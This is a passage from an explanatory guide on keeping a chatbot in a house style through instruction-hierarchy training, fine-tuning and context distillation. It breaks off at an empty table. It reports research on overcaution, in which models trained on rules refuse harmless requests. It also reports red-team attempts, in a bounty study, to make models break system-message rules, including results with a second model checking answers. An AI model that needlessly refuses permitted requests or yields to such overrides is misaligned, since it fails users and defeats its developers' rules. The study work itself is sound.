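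The experiments don't isolate this effect. GPT-4o's answers differ from Mistral 7B's in quality and tone as well as compliance, so the model may have learned to write more like GPT-4o in general. The DPO stage also added new data. Mu and colleagues also tried SimPO, a related method that uses the same pairs but no frozen copy of the model. It improved Llama 3 8B far less than DPO did, to 48.5% on handwritten cases and 28.4% on distractors. Rejected answers are evidently not sufficient on their own, though the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for SimPO to keep training stable.

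In a more recent experiment, reported in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) paired system and user messages that each ask for a simple text operation on the other. In one pair, the system message says to wrap the user's message in tags, and the user's message says to swap upper and lower case in the system message. A short program carries out both operations, so neither answer comes from a better writer. The result of the system's instruction is the preferred answer, and the result of the user's is the rejected one.

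DPO on 9,544 such pairs improved two current small models on four benchmarks of realistic conflicts, none of which resembled the training data. Performance under conflict, as a percentage of performance on the same task without conflict, rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B. Their average scores on tasks without conflicts changed by +1.7 and −1.1 points, respectively. These results show that DPO can teach a model which instructions take precedence without a stronger model to imitate. It's unclear whether the rejected answers were necessary, because Chen and colleagues didn't train a version on the preferred answers alone.

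### Training for precedence in 2026

Geng and colleagues also used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on four of their six kinds of conflict, then tested it on the other two. The gains were inconsistent, and the researchers called for deeper changes to how models are built. They also acknowledged that their training was minimal and that reinforcement learning might do better. Chen and colleagues later got large gains on unseen conflicts with ordinary LoRA and DPO, which supports that caveat more than the call for deeper changes.

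OpenAI's work with reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks that were trivial except for conflicting instructions, so the model could fail only by obeying the wrong message. On OpenAI's internal set of conversations in which developer and user instructions conflict, the share of correct responses rose from 83% to 95%. On RealGuardrails, the model's score rose from 82% to 89% on handwritten cases and from 88% to 95% on distractors. Even before this training, it did much better than GPT-4o had.

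A model can learn to follow its rules too strictly and begin to refuse harmless requests. Guo and colleagues included tasks in which a request looks forbidden but isn't, such as asking for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. When they left these tasks out, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83, and its helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 0.77 to 0.61. Chen and colleagues saw a milder sign of the same problem when, in a small fraction of cases, a model did better on a task with a conflicting message than without one. The equivalent at the institute would be a chatbot that refuses to answer in French because the house style doesn't mention it.

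Prompts can only partly replace this training. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites earlier work in which describing the hierarchy in the prompt helped little when instructions conflicted. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the user's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly reduced its general ability. After training, such measures improved robustness little, and some lowered it, while general ability fell more than before. Reminders that help one model through a long conversation can therefore be useless or harmful with another, so the editors should retest them whenever they change models.

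Most developers can choose a model already trained for precedence instead of doing that training themselves. An institute that uses a commercial model can test each candidate by giving it the house style and fifty contrary requests, then checking whether it keeps the firm rules and grants the permitted changes. An institute that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own answers should run the same test before and after, because fine-tuning could weaken precedence, as SFT weakened Llama 3.1's resistance to distractors.

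### Deliberate attempts to override a rule

No training fully protects a model from a determined person. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to try to make models break simple rules in the system message, usually for a shared bounty of $510 per combination of model and task. They succeeded on 36.2% of the tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini, 11.7% against the trained version, and 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model checked each answer for violations. Participants averaged 33 to 52 attempts per task, so the success rates per attempt were much lower, at 1.5%, 0.4% and 0.2% in the same order. In a separate test, the researchers trained another model to attack the trained version, and the attacker's success rate rose over the course of its training.

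A house style needs less protection than a password, because a reader who gets the chatbot to produce an em dash harms nobody. Preventing that isn't worth refusing ordinary requests. The easiest protection is to check each finished answer. Code that counts words and searches for dashes never processes the reader's message as an instruction, so no wording can make it let a violation through. For the plain-tone rule, the institute's software can give the LLM judge only the answer and the rule, so that the reader's message can't directly influence the verdict.

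## Fine-tuning on examples of the wanted style

The institute can train a model on answers that already follow the rules instead of telling it the rules. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of those answers token by token, so the editors don't have to describe the style. But they must supply hundreds or thousands of answers that are right in every detail, and preparing these usually takes more work than the training run.

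### Collecting or generating examples

An institute that has answered readers' letters for years may already have suitable pairs of questions and answers. One without such an archive can have a language model write them, as Marquardt and Brule did for their study of conversational tone. They were thinking of voice assistants, because an answer written like a Wikipedia article sounds unnatural when read aloud. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a section of a Wikipedia article and had it write a question and answer, then rewrite the answer in a conversational tone. In one answer about a swimming pool, "was shut down in 1967" became "Well, the pool closed down in 1967".

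Another way to build training examples is to start with finished text and generate a prompt to match it, which researchers call instruction back-translation. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, wanted models that write like particular novelists, such as Margaret Atwood, but novels don't come with prompts. They cut each author's books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each excerpt. They then trained the models to produce each excerpt from its description.

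The institute could do the same with its published summaries by having a model write, for each paragraph, a question it answers. The fine-tuned model would then learn from the editors' own prose instead of picking up the habits of a model that rewrote the examples. But these paragraphs rarely begin with the answer to a reader's question, so an editor would have to adjust many of them.

### Filtering with the rule checkers

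Training treats every example as correct, so the institute should run its rule checkers on the examples first. Marquardt and Brule required each rewritten answer to have a Flesch reading-ease score of at least 75. Gemini simplified any answer that scored lower again, up to three times, and the researchers discarded those that still fell short.

Discarding the answers that fail a filter removes more answers on some subjects than on others. An answer about statistical methods needs long words, so it is more likely to fail a readability filter than an answer about a swimming pool. A 150-word limit similarly removes answers to complicated questions. The model would then get little practice in the cases where the style is hardest to keep. The editors should read the rejected answers and, if many are about one subject, rewrite those by hand.

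They should also read a sample of what passes. A checker for dashes and word counts accepts a wrong date.

### Varying everything except the style

A collection of texts by one author shows two things at once: how the author writes and what the author writes about. If $t$ is a text and $c$ is its content, the probability of finding $t$ in the collection is

$$p(t) = \sum_c p(t \mid c)\, p(c)$$

Here $p(t \mid c)$ describes the style, or how the author would express given content, and $p(c)$ describes the choice of subject. A developer wants the model to learn only the style, but if most of the institute's examples are about rents, the model may also learn to bring up rents.

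Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, measured how much this matters. They had models write passages with specified content in the style of 30 literary authors. They used six classifiers to test whether each passage read like the right author, and two language models to check whether it had the right content. The last column shows BLEU, which measures overlap with the text of the author's books on a scale from 0 to 100.

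| Method | Style similarity | Content kept | Overlap with training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning on the author's text | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

Plain fine-tuning came much closer to the authors' styles than prompting did, but it often lost the content and copied far more from the books. When the researchers asked the plainly fine-tuned model to write about a group of stranded people in the style of the American writer Hamlin Garland, it kept repeating "we were together", and only two of the six classifiers recognised Garland.

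EDITORS, their own method, begins by training a LoRA correction on plain restatements of the same passages, which keep the events and drop the style. From this correction the researchers extract the $k$ directions in the model's internal activations that matter most for content, and collect them in a matrix $V$. They then train a second correction on the original passages, but replace each activation $x$ with

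$$x' = x - VV^{\top}x$$

which removes the part of $x$ that lies along those directions. Raising $k$ from 4 to 16 increased the content score from 54.7 to 69.5 and barely changed style similarity. Four of the six classifiers were trained with the EDITORS method themselves, which could have favoured it, but all six ranked the methods in the same order.

The institute probably doesn't need a method this complex, because its rules concern form much more than subject, and the question in each example already sets the subject of the answer. A varied set of questions is a simpler protection. *LIMA* (2023), an influential study of training with little data, used 1,000 examples in which the answers shared one style and the questions were as diverse as possible. Marquardt and Brule drew on random Wikipedia articles and rejected any new question that was too close in meaning to one they already had.

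An institute can't choose its subjects so freely, but it can spread the examples over all its publications. It should also vary how readers ask, from one-word questions to long ones full of bullet points and dashes, and include follow-up questions late in a conversation. The examples should cover permitted exceptions too. If readers may ask for 300 words, some examples should show a reader doing so and getting a longer answer. Otherwise, the tuned model may keep to 150 words even when asked for more.

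### The system prompt in the training examples

The developer has to choose what system prompt, if any, to include in the training examples, because the training loss depends on it as well as on the question. If the examples have no system prompt, the model learns to write in the house style by default. If they all begin with a short cue, such as "Answer in the house style", the style may weaken when the cue is missing. If they contain the full rules, they train the model to follow them, but the institute still has to send the rules with every request.

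Whichever system prompt an institute uses in training, the safest course is to keep using it afterwards, because the model learned the style under that prompt. Marquardt and Brule did this with a two-sentence prompt that described a helpful assistant with "a natural, conversational tone, like in a spoken conversation". They didn't test the fine-tuned models without the prompt, so their results reflect the combined effect of training and a short instruction, and it remains unclear from the study whether an institute could drop its prompt after training.

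### Holding out a test set and training

Before training, the editors need to set some examples aside. Marquardt and Brule kept 1,000 of their 10,000 pairs for testing and trained on sets of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 9,000. The institute should keep all examples about the same publication in the same set, because two questions about one publication are so similar that training on the first partly exposes the model to the second. It also needs one held-out set for choosing the training settings and another that nobody looks at until the end.

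Training settings can matter more than the number of examples. Marquardt and Brule trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open-weight model, in 18 ways, combining three LoRA ranks, three learning rates (how far each update moves the weights) and two levels of numerical precision for the frozen weights. The table shows the share of answers that reached the target score of 60, with the range across the three ranks.

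| Precision and learning rate | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 0.0001 | 36–37% | 41–43% | 46–51% |
| 16-bit, 0.0002 | 40–44% | 43–44% | 63–82% |
| 16-bit, 0.001 | 47–51% | 87–93% | 96–98% |
| 8-bit, 0.0001 | 23–32% | 91–93% | 96–97% |
| 8-bit, 0.0002 | 54–78% | 95–96% | 97% |
| 8-bit, 0.001 | 92–95% | 97% | 97–98% |

In Marquardt and Brule's results, 100 examples took the small Llama past 90% in only 3 of the 18 settings, all of them with 8-bit weights and the highest learning rate. The results for this model therefore don't support their claim that 100 examples were enough for "most model configurations". With 1,000 examples, the model passed 90% in 11 settings. At the lowest learning rate with 16-bit weights, about half of its answers were still below the target with 9,000 examples.

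Part of the reason may be that training on 100 examples involved very few updates. The program went through the data five times and adjusted the weights after every 32 examples, for a total of 15 to 20 updates, compared with about 1,400 for the largest set. An institute with only 100 good examples could go through them more often or raise the learning rate, but either would increase the risk of overfitting. The researchers speculate that the rounding errors of 8-bit weights helped by preventing overfitting.

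A developer who tries only one learning rate and gets 40% could easily conclude that fine-tuning doesn't work for style or needs far more data. Trying three learning rates first takes much less work than writing another thousand examples.

### What the tone-of-voice study shows

The main result of the study compares each model with a detailed system prompt to the same model after training on 9,000 examples.

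| Model | Prompted | Tuned on 100 examples | Tuned on 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29.4% | 90.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.6% | 90.1% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.1% | 23–95% | 97.4% |

With 1,000 test questions, these gaps are far too large to be due to chance, and the difference is obvious in the answers. When asked about the advantage of a common method for releasing software, the prompted GPT-4o mini listed faster development and fewer bugs, like a brochure, while the tuned version replied that the method "just automates the boring stuff".

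The study is weaker evidence that prompting can't produce the wanted style. The researchers selected the training answers with the same readability formula that they used to compare the methods. In the prompt, they asked for one to four sentences in a conversational tone and a Flesch score above 60, which a model can't calculate as it writes. They included no sample answers, although they had thousands, and didn't explain that short sentences and common words would raise the score.

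The training data is also evidence for prompting. All 10,000 answers came from a prompted model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which reached 75 on the same scale after a rewriting step and a few retries. Gemini is larger than the models in the test, and the data excludes answers that failed, but a developer with a checker could run the same procedure on live answers and skip the training if the extra delay and cost were acceptable. The test therefore compares one attempt by a small prompted model with a small model trained on the filtered output of a larger one.

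Marquardt and Brule report that tuning didn't harm the content. For the small Llama, the average similarity in meaning between its answers and the expected ones rose from 0.79 to about 0.85. But the expected answers were in the conversational style, so the tuned model may have scored higher partly because its style was closer to theirs.

The researchers work for Restack, which sells a system for deploying custom models, and the paper ends by recommending that system. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and the dataset is public, but it is a reason for independent researchers to repeat the study with a better prompt. For now, the study shows that SFT can give small models a consistent tone with modest amounts of data.

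A thousand examples may be worth collecting even when a hundred seem to work. GPT-4o mini missed the target in 9.2% of answers after fine-tuning on 100 examples and in 3.1% after 1,000. Using 9,000 examples reduced this only to 2.2%, a drop close to the margin of error.

### The literary-style study

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a much more careful comparison and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis. They recruited 28 expert writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes. Both the writers and the models had to write excerpts of up to 450 words, each with specified content and in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors.

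For the prompted condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the human writers, including 20 excerpts from the author's work and a description of the author's style written by doctoral students of English literature. For the fine-tuned condition, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each. They excluded the passage that the model would later imitate from the training data.

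The same experts and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a human writer and one by a model, without knowing which was which. They judged either which excerpt was better written or which was closer in style to a passage by the author. They made 10,920 judgements in total.

The study reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the model's excerpt with probability $p$, the ratio compares the odds of choosing the model with the odds of choosing the human:

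$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that $p/(1-p) = \sqrt{8.16} = 2.86$, so readers chose the model's excerpt 74% of the time. That is nearly three times as often as they chose the human's, not eight times. The table converts all the ratios this way.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
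| Experts, closeness of style | 0.16 (29% chose the model) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Experts, quality of writing | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, closeness of style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality of writing | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) give different percentages for the experts in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* because they count majority verdicts of three judges. The experts preferred the human text to that of prompted models in 82.7% of cases, but preferred the fine-tuned models' text in 62%.

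Fine-tuning also removed most of the signs of machine writing. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Experts tended to reject prompted excerpts that scored high on the detector. Clichés accounted for 16.4% of this link between scores and rejection, and after fine-tuning their share fell to a statistically insignificant 1.3%. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from removing GPT-4o's own style, regardless of which author's style replaced it.

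Training each model and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. Readers' preferences showed almost no relation to how much an author had published, though the training data included two books by Tony Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami. At the study's price of $25 per million tokens, even the cheapest model trained on close to a million tokens, several times as many as 1,000 answers of 150 words contain. The study therefore doesn't show that a few pages would be enough.

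The objection that the prompt was weak has much less force here than against the tone-of-voice study, since few developers would write one as thorough. But the two conditions still differed in several ways besides the method:

- The tuned models saw far more of each author's writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon put the difference at 583 times as many tokens on average. The study can't separate the effect of changing the weights from the effect of reading the complete works.
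- The researchers used GPT-4o to correct grammar and inconsistencies in the tuned models' excerpts, and generated a new excerpt when one left out required content or copied the original. They describe no such clean-up for the prompted excerpts.
- Readers never compared a prompted excerpt with a tuned one. They compared each with human writing, and the prompted results average over three models and 50 authors, while the tuned results come from one model and 30 authors.
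- Each tuned model wrote only one excerpt, so all the judgements of fine-tuning concern 30 texts.

None of these, except perhaps the amount of text, seems large enough to explain by itself the rise from 29% to 74%. The effect was also consistent across authors. For 29 of the 30, readers judging style chose the tuned model's excerpt over the human's more than half the time.

The result matters most to the institute if it wants answers in a particular writer's style. Nobody can write down a novelist's style as five rules, and the models of 2024 did not reproduce it when given a description and 20 samples. If the editors wanted answers that sounded like the institute's founder, this study would be a good reason to fine-tune on everything she wrote. It is much less relevant to whether to fine-tune for a word limit or the ban on em dashes, because each of those rules fits in one sentence.

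### Prompted imitation with newer models

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now several generations old, and newer models may be better at imitating a style from a prompt. Two studies from 2026 suggest that a gap remains. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had models including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro write reviews in the style of individual reviewers. The imitations moved only part of the way towards the reviewers' styles, and a complex prompt worked barely better than a simple one.

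*Beating the Style Detector* (2026) tested how well a classifier could distinguish models' imitations of individual people from human writing. It reports the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen imitation higher than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.952 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.931 for GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.5, text length alone gave 0.880, so most of the detectable difference was in length, which a word limit in the prompt might fix. For Opus, length alone gave 0.517, barely better than guessing, and the difference was one of style.

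A classifier can detect differences that no reader would notice or mind, so these results don't show that readers would still reject the imitations. Neither study repeats the comparison with fine-tuning. An up-to-date version of the literary study would compare a fine-tuned current model with the same model given several whole books in its prompt, which would reduce the difference in how much text each version gets.

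Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, compared SFT on each person's past writing with a prompt that contained five samples of it, using two small open-weight models with 8 billion weights each. The models had to write paper titles, news headlines and tweets as a given person would. On paper titles, Qwen3-8B scored 0.461 after SFT and 0.372 with samples in the prompt, on a measure of word overlap with the titles the person really wrote. That measure rewards matching the subject as well as the style, and a title leaves little room for style.

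The way a prompt uses its samples also matters. Patel, Kini and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation*, worked with three recent low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, which had to write abstracts, reviews and Reddit posts in the style of particular people. The basic prompt contained the four past texts by the person that were most relevant to the new task. Their improved method adds three steps:

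1. The model fills in a profile of the person's style under 28 headings, such as punctuation habits and ways of opening a paragraph, and quotes evidence for each entry.
2. It writes a draft from the four samples, without looking at the profile.
3. It revises the draft twice against the profile and the samples, concentrating the second time on whatever it rated weakest.

This scored higher than the basic prompt in 25 of 27 comparisons of word overlap with the real text, by 10.2% on average. When the model wrote from the profile without the samples, it did worse in all 27. In the basic prompt, relevant samples also worked better than random ones every time. Telling the model in a single request to silently identify the person's habits before writing worked nearly as well as the full method and cost much less.

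The best prompt to compare with a fine-tuned model therefore includes approved answers and a revision step as well as rules. The institute's software could pick the four or five approved answers closest to each new question, add them after the rules, and have the model revise its draft once. This takes little extra writing because the training examples already exist by this stage.

Fine-tuning doesn't always work better than prompting. *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (2026) compared ways to make answers express a given emotion. The fine-tuned model did better than prompts without examples but worse than a prompt with a few examples. Its answers expressed the emotion, but they were less often correct. They were also repetitive, even after the researchers limited their length, with lists such as "It can get infected, it can get burned,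 it can get cut". A problem with the training data or settings could have caused these faults, so the result is better evidence that fine-tuning can go wrong than that prompts are better for tone.

*Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) found prompting and LoRA both effective at matching a body of text. Prompting improved the fit to *Don Quixote* by 76.7%, and LoRA improved the fit to a collection of news headlines by 93.3%. The two figures come from different texts, so the difference between them is only weak evidence that LoRA works better.

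### Does fine-tuning only select a style?

*LIMA* offered a general explanation, the superficial alignment hypothesis, for why so few examples can change how a model writes. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training on large amounts of text, and later training mainly teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with users. If so, SFT for a house style makes the model consistently use a plain way of writing that it could already produce, rather than teaching it to write plainly.

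Two results from Lin and colleagues (2024) supported this view. As *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recounts, they found that SFT mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens. They also showed that URIAL, a method that uses a carefully designed prompt, can make a model follow instructions without SFT. If a prompt can bring out the same behaviour as SFT, the model must already have been capable of it.

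Later work supports the claim about style but rejects the broader one. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned models of several families and sizes on increasing numbers of examples of tasks such as mathematics. Style and format stopped improving much after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 1 billion weights. A small amount of SFT on form alone was enough to teach the model how to lay out an answer, and its reasoning improved during the reinforcement learning that followed.

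The hypothesis was always vague about what counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with something measurable. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define the complexity of the task as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help:

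$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

A prompt, a set of training examples and a LoRA correction can be compared by size because each counts as part of the program that brings a model to a given score. The shortest such program is impossible to compute, but any program that works sets an upper limit on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and following instructions, and found that programs of 151 kilobytes could bring models to strong scores on some of these tasks. Models straight from their original training often needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach the same scores, far more than models that had been through further training, as every commercial chatbot has.

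They didn't test a house style, but the definition helps to compare the institute's options. The sample system prompt given earlier takes less than a kilobyte. A rank-16 LoRA correction to a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about 260 kilobytes, and 1,000 example answers of 150 words take about a megabyte. The extra information in the other two is unnecessary if the prompt reaches the compliance rate the editors need, but if the prompt stops at 90% and the target is 99%, the longer programs may be the only ones that reach it. Whether to fine-tune therefore depends on the target $\delta$ as much as on the style.

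The literary study is compatible with this view, even though prompts with 20 samples failed to produce the authors' styles and training on the complete works succeeded. GPT-4o may have picked up those styles in its original training, which probably included many of the books, and fine-tuning may only have made it use them. Fine-tuning may also have taught it something new. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because the researchers didn't vary the amount of training text for any one author.

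Before collecting any training data, the editors can roughly check whether the model can already write in the style they want. They can give it their best prompt, generate 20 answers to each of a few dozen questions, and look at the best ones. If most questions get at least a few answers in exactly the right style, fine-tuning would mainly have to make the model write that way reliably, and a few hundred filtered examples are a sensible first attempt. If none of the answers is right, as might happen with the founder's voice, the model probably has to learn the style from much more text.

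## Distilling a system prompt into the weights

Context distillation combines the two methods by training a model to write without the system prompt the way it would with it. A teacher model sees the prompt, and a student model learns to match the teacher's writing without it. Both usually start as copies of the same model. The editors can therefore do most of their work on the prompt and train a model only once the prompt is good enough to distil.

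### Origins

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They took a language model that could only continue text and made it act as a polite, helpful assistant by putting 14 invented conversations before each request. This prompt was 4,600 words long and filled more than half of the model's context window.

Fine-tuning the model on the prompt's text would save that space, but it wouldn't have the same effect as the prompt. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list that counts from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model trained on the list learns that such lists are common, but it doesn't predict that a new text will begin with 64. Similarly, training a model on the text of the institute's five rules would make it better at writing style guides rather than at following them.

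They instead trained a copy of the model to give the same probabilities on ordinary text without the prompt as the original gave with it. The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many of their tests. People who chatted with both preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation made the model slightly worse.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) developed this into a general method and tested it on ten language tasks. The teacher was given a description of the task and four examples, while the student saw only the text to work on. On a measure of overlap with reference answers, the student scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 after it, compared with the teacher's 43.4. Distillation therefore closed about three quarters of the gap, and the student's inputs and outputs used one-eleventh as many tokens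 as the teacher's.

### Training on the teacher's answers

For the institute, the simpler version of the method would have five steps:

1. Write the best system prompt possible and measure its compliance rate.
2. Collect a few thousand questions from readers, or have a model generate them.
3. Have the prompted model answer each question.
4. Discard the answers that break a rule.
5. Delete the system prompt from each example, and train the student on the questions and answers by SFT.

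Marquardt and Brule used a similar procedure to produce their conversational training data.

The teacher's prompt can be far more elaborate than one the institute would send with every live request. It can include instructions to draft, check and revise, along with dozens of approved answers. Snell and colleagues train the student only on the teacher's final answer, not its intermediate reasoning, so the student learns to produce the revised version directly.

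A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can also train the student to match them, as *RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) explains in its summary of the standard method. The probabilities give the student more information than the answer alone. For example, where the teacher chose a comma, they can show that a full stop was almost as likely.

The choice of training questions determines when the student applies what it has learned. Snell and colleagues trained a student to perform one of four tasks depending on a number in its input, then reassigned the numbers and trained it again. When each number always came with the same kind of text, the student mostly ignored the number and went by the text. Given the wrong number, it still correctly performed the task usually paired with the text 61% of the time. Pairing every number with all kinds of text cut this to 16%. If the institute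 wants the style to depend on a short cue, such as "Answer in the house style", it should also train on the same kinds of question without the cue, paired with ordinary answers. The experiment also shows that a second round of distillation can overwrite the first, which the institute would need whenever it changes a rule.

Training only on examples without instructions can also make a model worse at using instructions it still needs. In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that can load "skills", which are packages of instructions for particular kinds of task. They removed the instructions for general skills from successful transcripts and trained models on the result. After this training, Qwen3-8B loaded a specialised skill in 13% of the cases that called for one, down from 50%. Adding a quarter as many transcripts with the instructions intact raised the rate to 53%.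 An institute that plans to give its distilled model other instructions should keep some examples with system prompts in the training data.

### On-policy context distillation

In the simpler version, the student trains only on text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. For example, if the student opens an answer with "There are three main findings:", which the prompted teacher never does, no training example shows how to continue from there, so the student may write a bullet list, as it did before training.

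Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, avoid it by having the student write the answers during training. ("On-policy" means that a model learns from its own outputs.) Each training step works as follows:

1. The student answers a question without the system prompt.
2. The teacher reads the system prompt, the question and the student's answer. It writes nothing, but at each position it computes the probabilities it would have given to the next token.
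3. The training program measures how far the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference.

The quantity to minimise is KL(student(y | x) || teacher(y | x, s)), or in full

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\Big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}; \theta)\,\Big\|\,p(\cdot \mid s, x, y_{<t}; \theta_T)\Big)\right]$$

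Here $x$ is the question, $s$ the system prompt, and $y$ the student's answer, which has $|y|$ tokens. The student has weights $\theta$, which training changes, and the teacher has weights $\theta_T$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over questions and the student's answers to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities $q$ differs from another set $p$:

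$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_v q(v)\,\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose that only two tokens are possible after "The survey covered forty towns", an em dash and a comma. The student gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher, which sees the ban on dashes, gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is

$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.05} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.95} = 1.49 - 0.35 = 1.14$$

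If training lowers the student's probability of a dash to 0.1, the divergence falls to 0.02. It reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

The on-policy order, KL(student || teacher), is better suited to bans because it penalises the student's remaining violations more heavily. The simpler version, when it uses probabilities, usually minimises KL(teacher || student), which gives little weight to tokens that the teacher rarely uses. If the teacher's probability of a dash is 0.1% and the student's is still 5%, KL(student || teacher) is 0.15 and KL(teacher || student) is 0.05.

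After the student writes "There are three main findings:", the teacher's probabilities still reflect the ban on lists, so the student gets guidance in situations that its own habits create. The guidance may be poor if the student has already gone badly wrong, because models tend to imitate the text before them. For this reason, *OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of role-play, discards the student's worst answers.

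Ye and colleagues recommend keeping the teacher's weights fixed during training. When the teacher changed along with the student, accuracy on medical questions was 50.0%, compared with 56.8% with a fixed teacher, and training sometimes became unstable.

On-policy training works poorly when the student never produces the wanted behaviour. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted maths problems by how often a model solved them unaided. On-policy distillation worked better than training on the teacher's answers for problems the model solved more than 60% of the time. On problems it failed in all 128 attempts, on-policy distillation achieved almost nothing, while training on the teacher's answers helped substantially.

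On-policy training learns from the model's own answers, so it has plenty of useful examples if the model already leaves out em dashes in some of the places where they would fit. It might not have enough if the model never cites by author and year unless told to. The institute could then start with SFT on the teacher's answers and switch to on-policy training once the format appears. Hao and colleagues combine SFT and on-policy training differently. Their teacher rewrites only the faulty part of the student's answer, continuing from the student's own words, and the student trains on that part. Their method is close to how an editor would replace a dash, although they tested it on maths, programming and agent tasks.

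### Copying the teacher's mistakes

A prompted model doesn't always follow its prompt, and a student can learn the lapses along with the style. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), a model complied with 86% of 200 requests whose system prompt contained one checkable rule, such as a limit of 80 words. Compliance fell to 58% when the researchers added a description of a writing style below the rule, and to 66% when the rule came last and explicitly overrode the style. The researchers therefore left conversations with system prompts out of this part of their training data.

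In the simpler version, filtering solves much of this problem and can make the student more reliable than its teacher, because the student trains only on answers that passed. But a filter removes only the faults it tests for. If the teacher tends to open with a needless summary and the filter doesn't check for that, the student will learn to do the same.

Filtering is less effective in on-policy training because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of finished answers. In the two-token example, the best possible student still gives the dash a probability of 0.05. With ten such places in an answer, about 40% of answers would contain at least one dash. The editors can fix this by adding samples and reminders to the teacher's prompt, which can be as long as necessary, until the teacher's dash rate is low enough.

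*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses another approach, in which the teacher scores each of the student's tokens under two prompts, one that encourages brief reasoning and one that encourages long reasoning. The reward is the difference between the two log-probabilities. The students' reasoning got much shorter without becoming less accurate. For the institute, the two prompts could be the house style and no prompt. If the teacher's probability of a dash were 0.05 with the rules and 0.6 without them, each dash would receive a reward of ln(0.05/0.6), or −2.5. That figure stays the same however rare the student's dashes become, so training could push their rate below the teacher's. Nobody seems to have tried this on punctuation, and a reward that never shrinks could also distort the rest of the text.

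### Results with system prompts

Ye and colleagues distilled two automatically optimised system prompts, one for answering multiple-choice medical questions and one for deciding whether a statement was harmful. They trained for 50 steps of 128 questions each and tested on 500 held-out items per task. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task and model | Original, no prompt | Original with prompt | Trained on teacher's answers, no prompt | On-policy, no prompt |
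|---|---|---|---|---|
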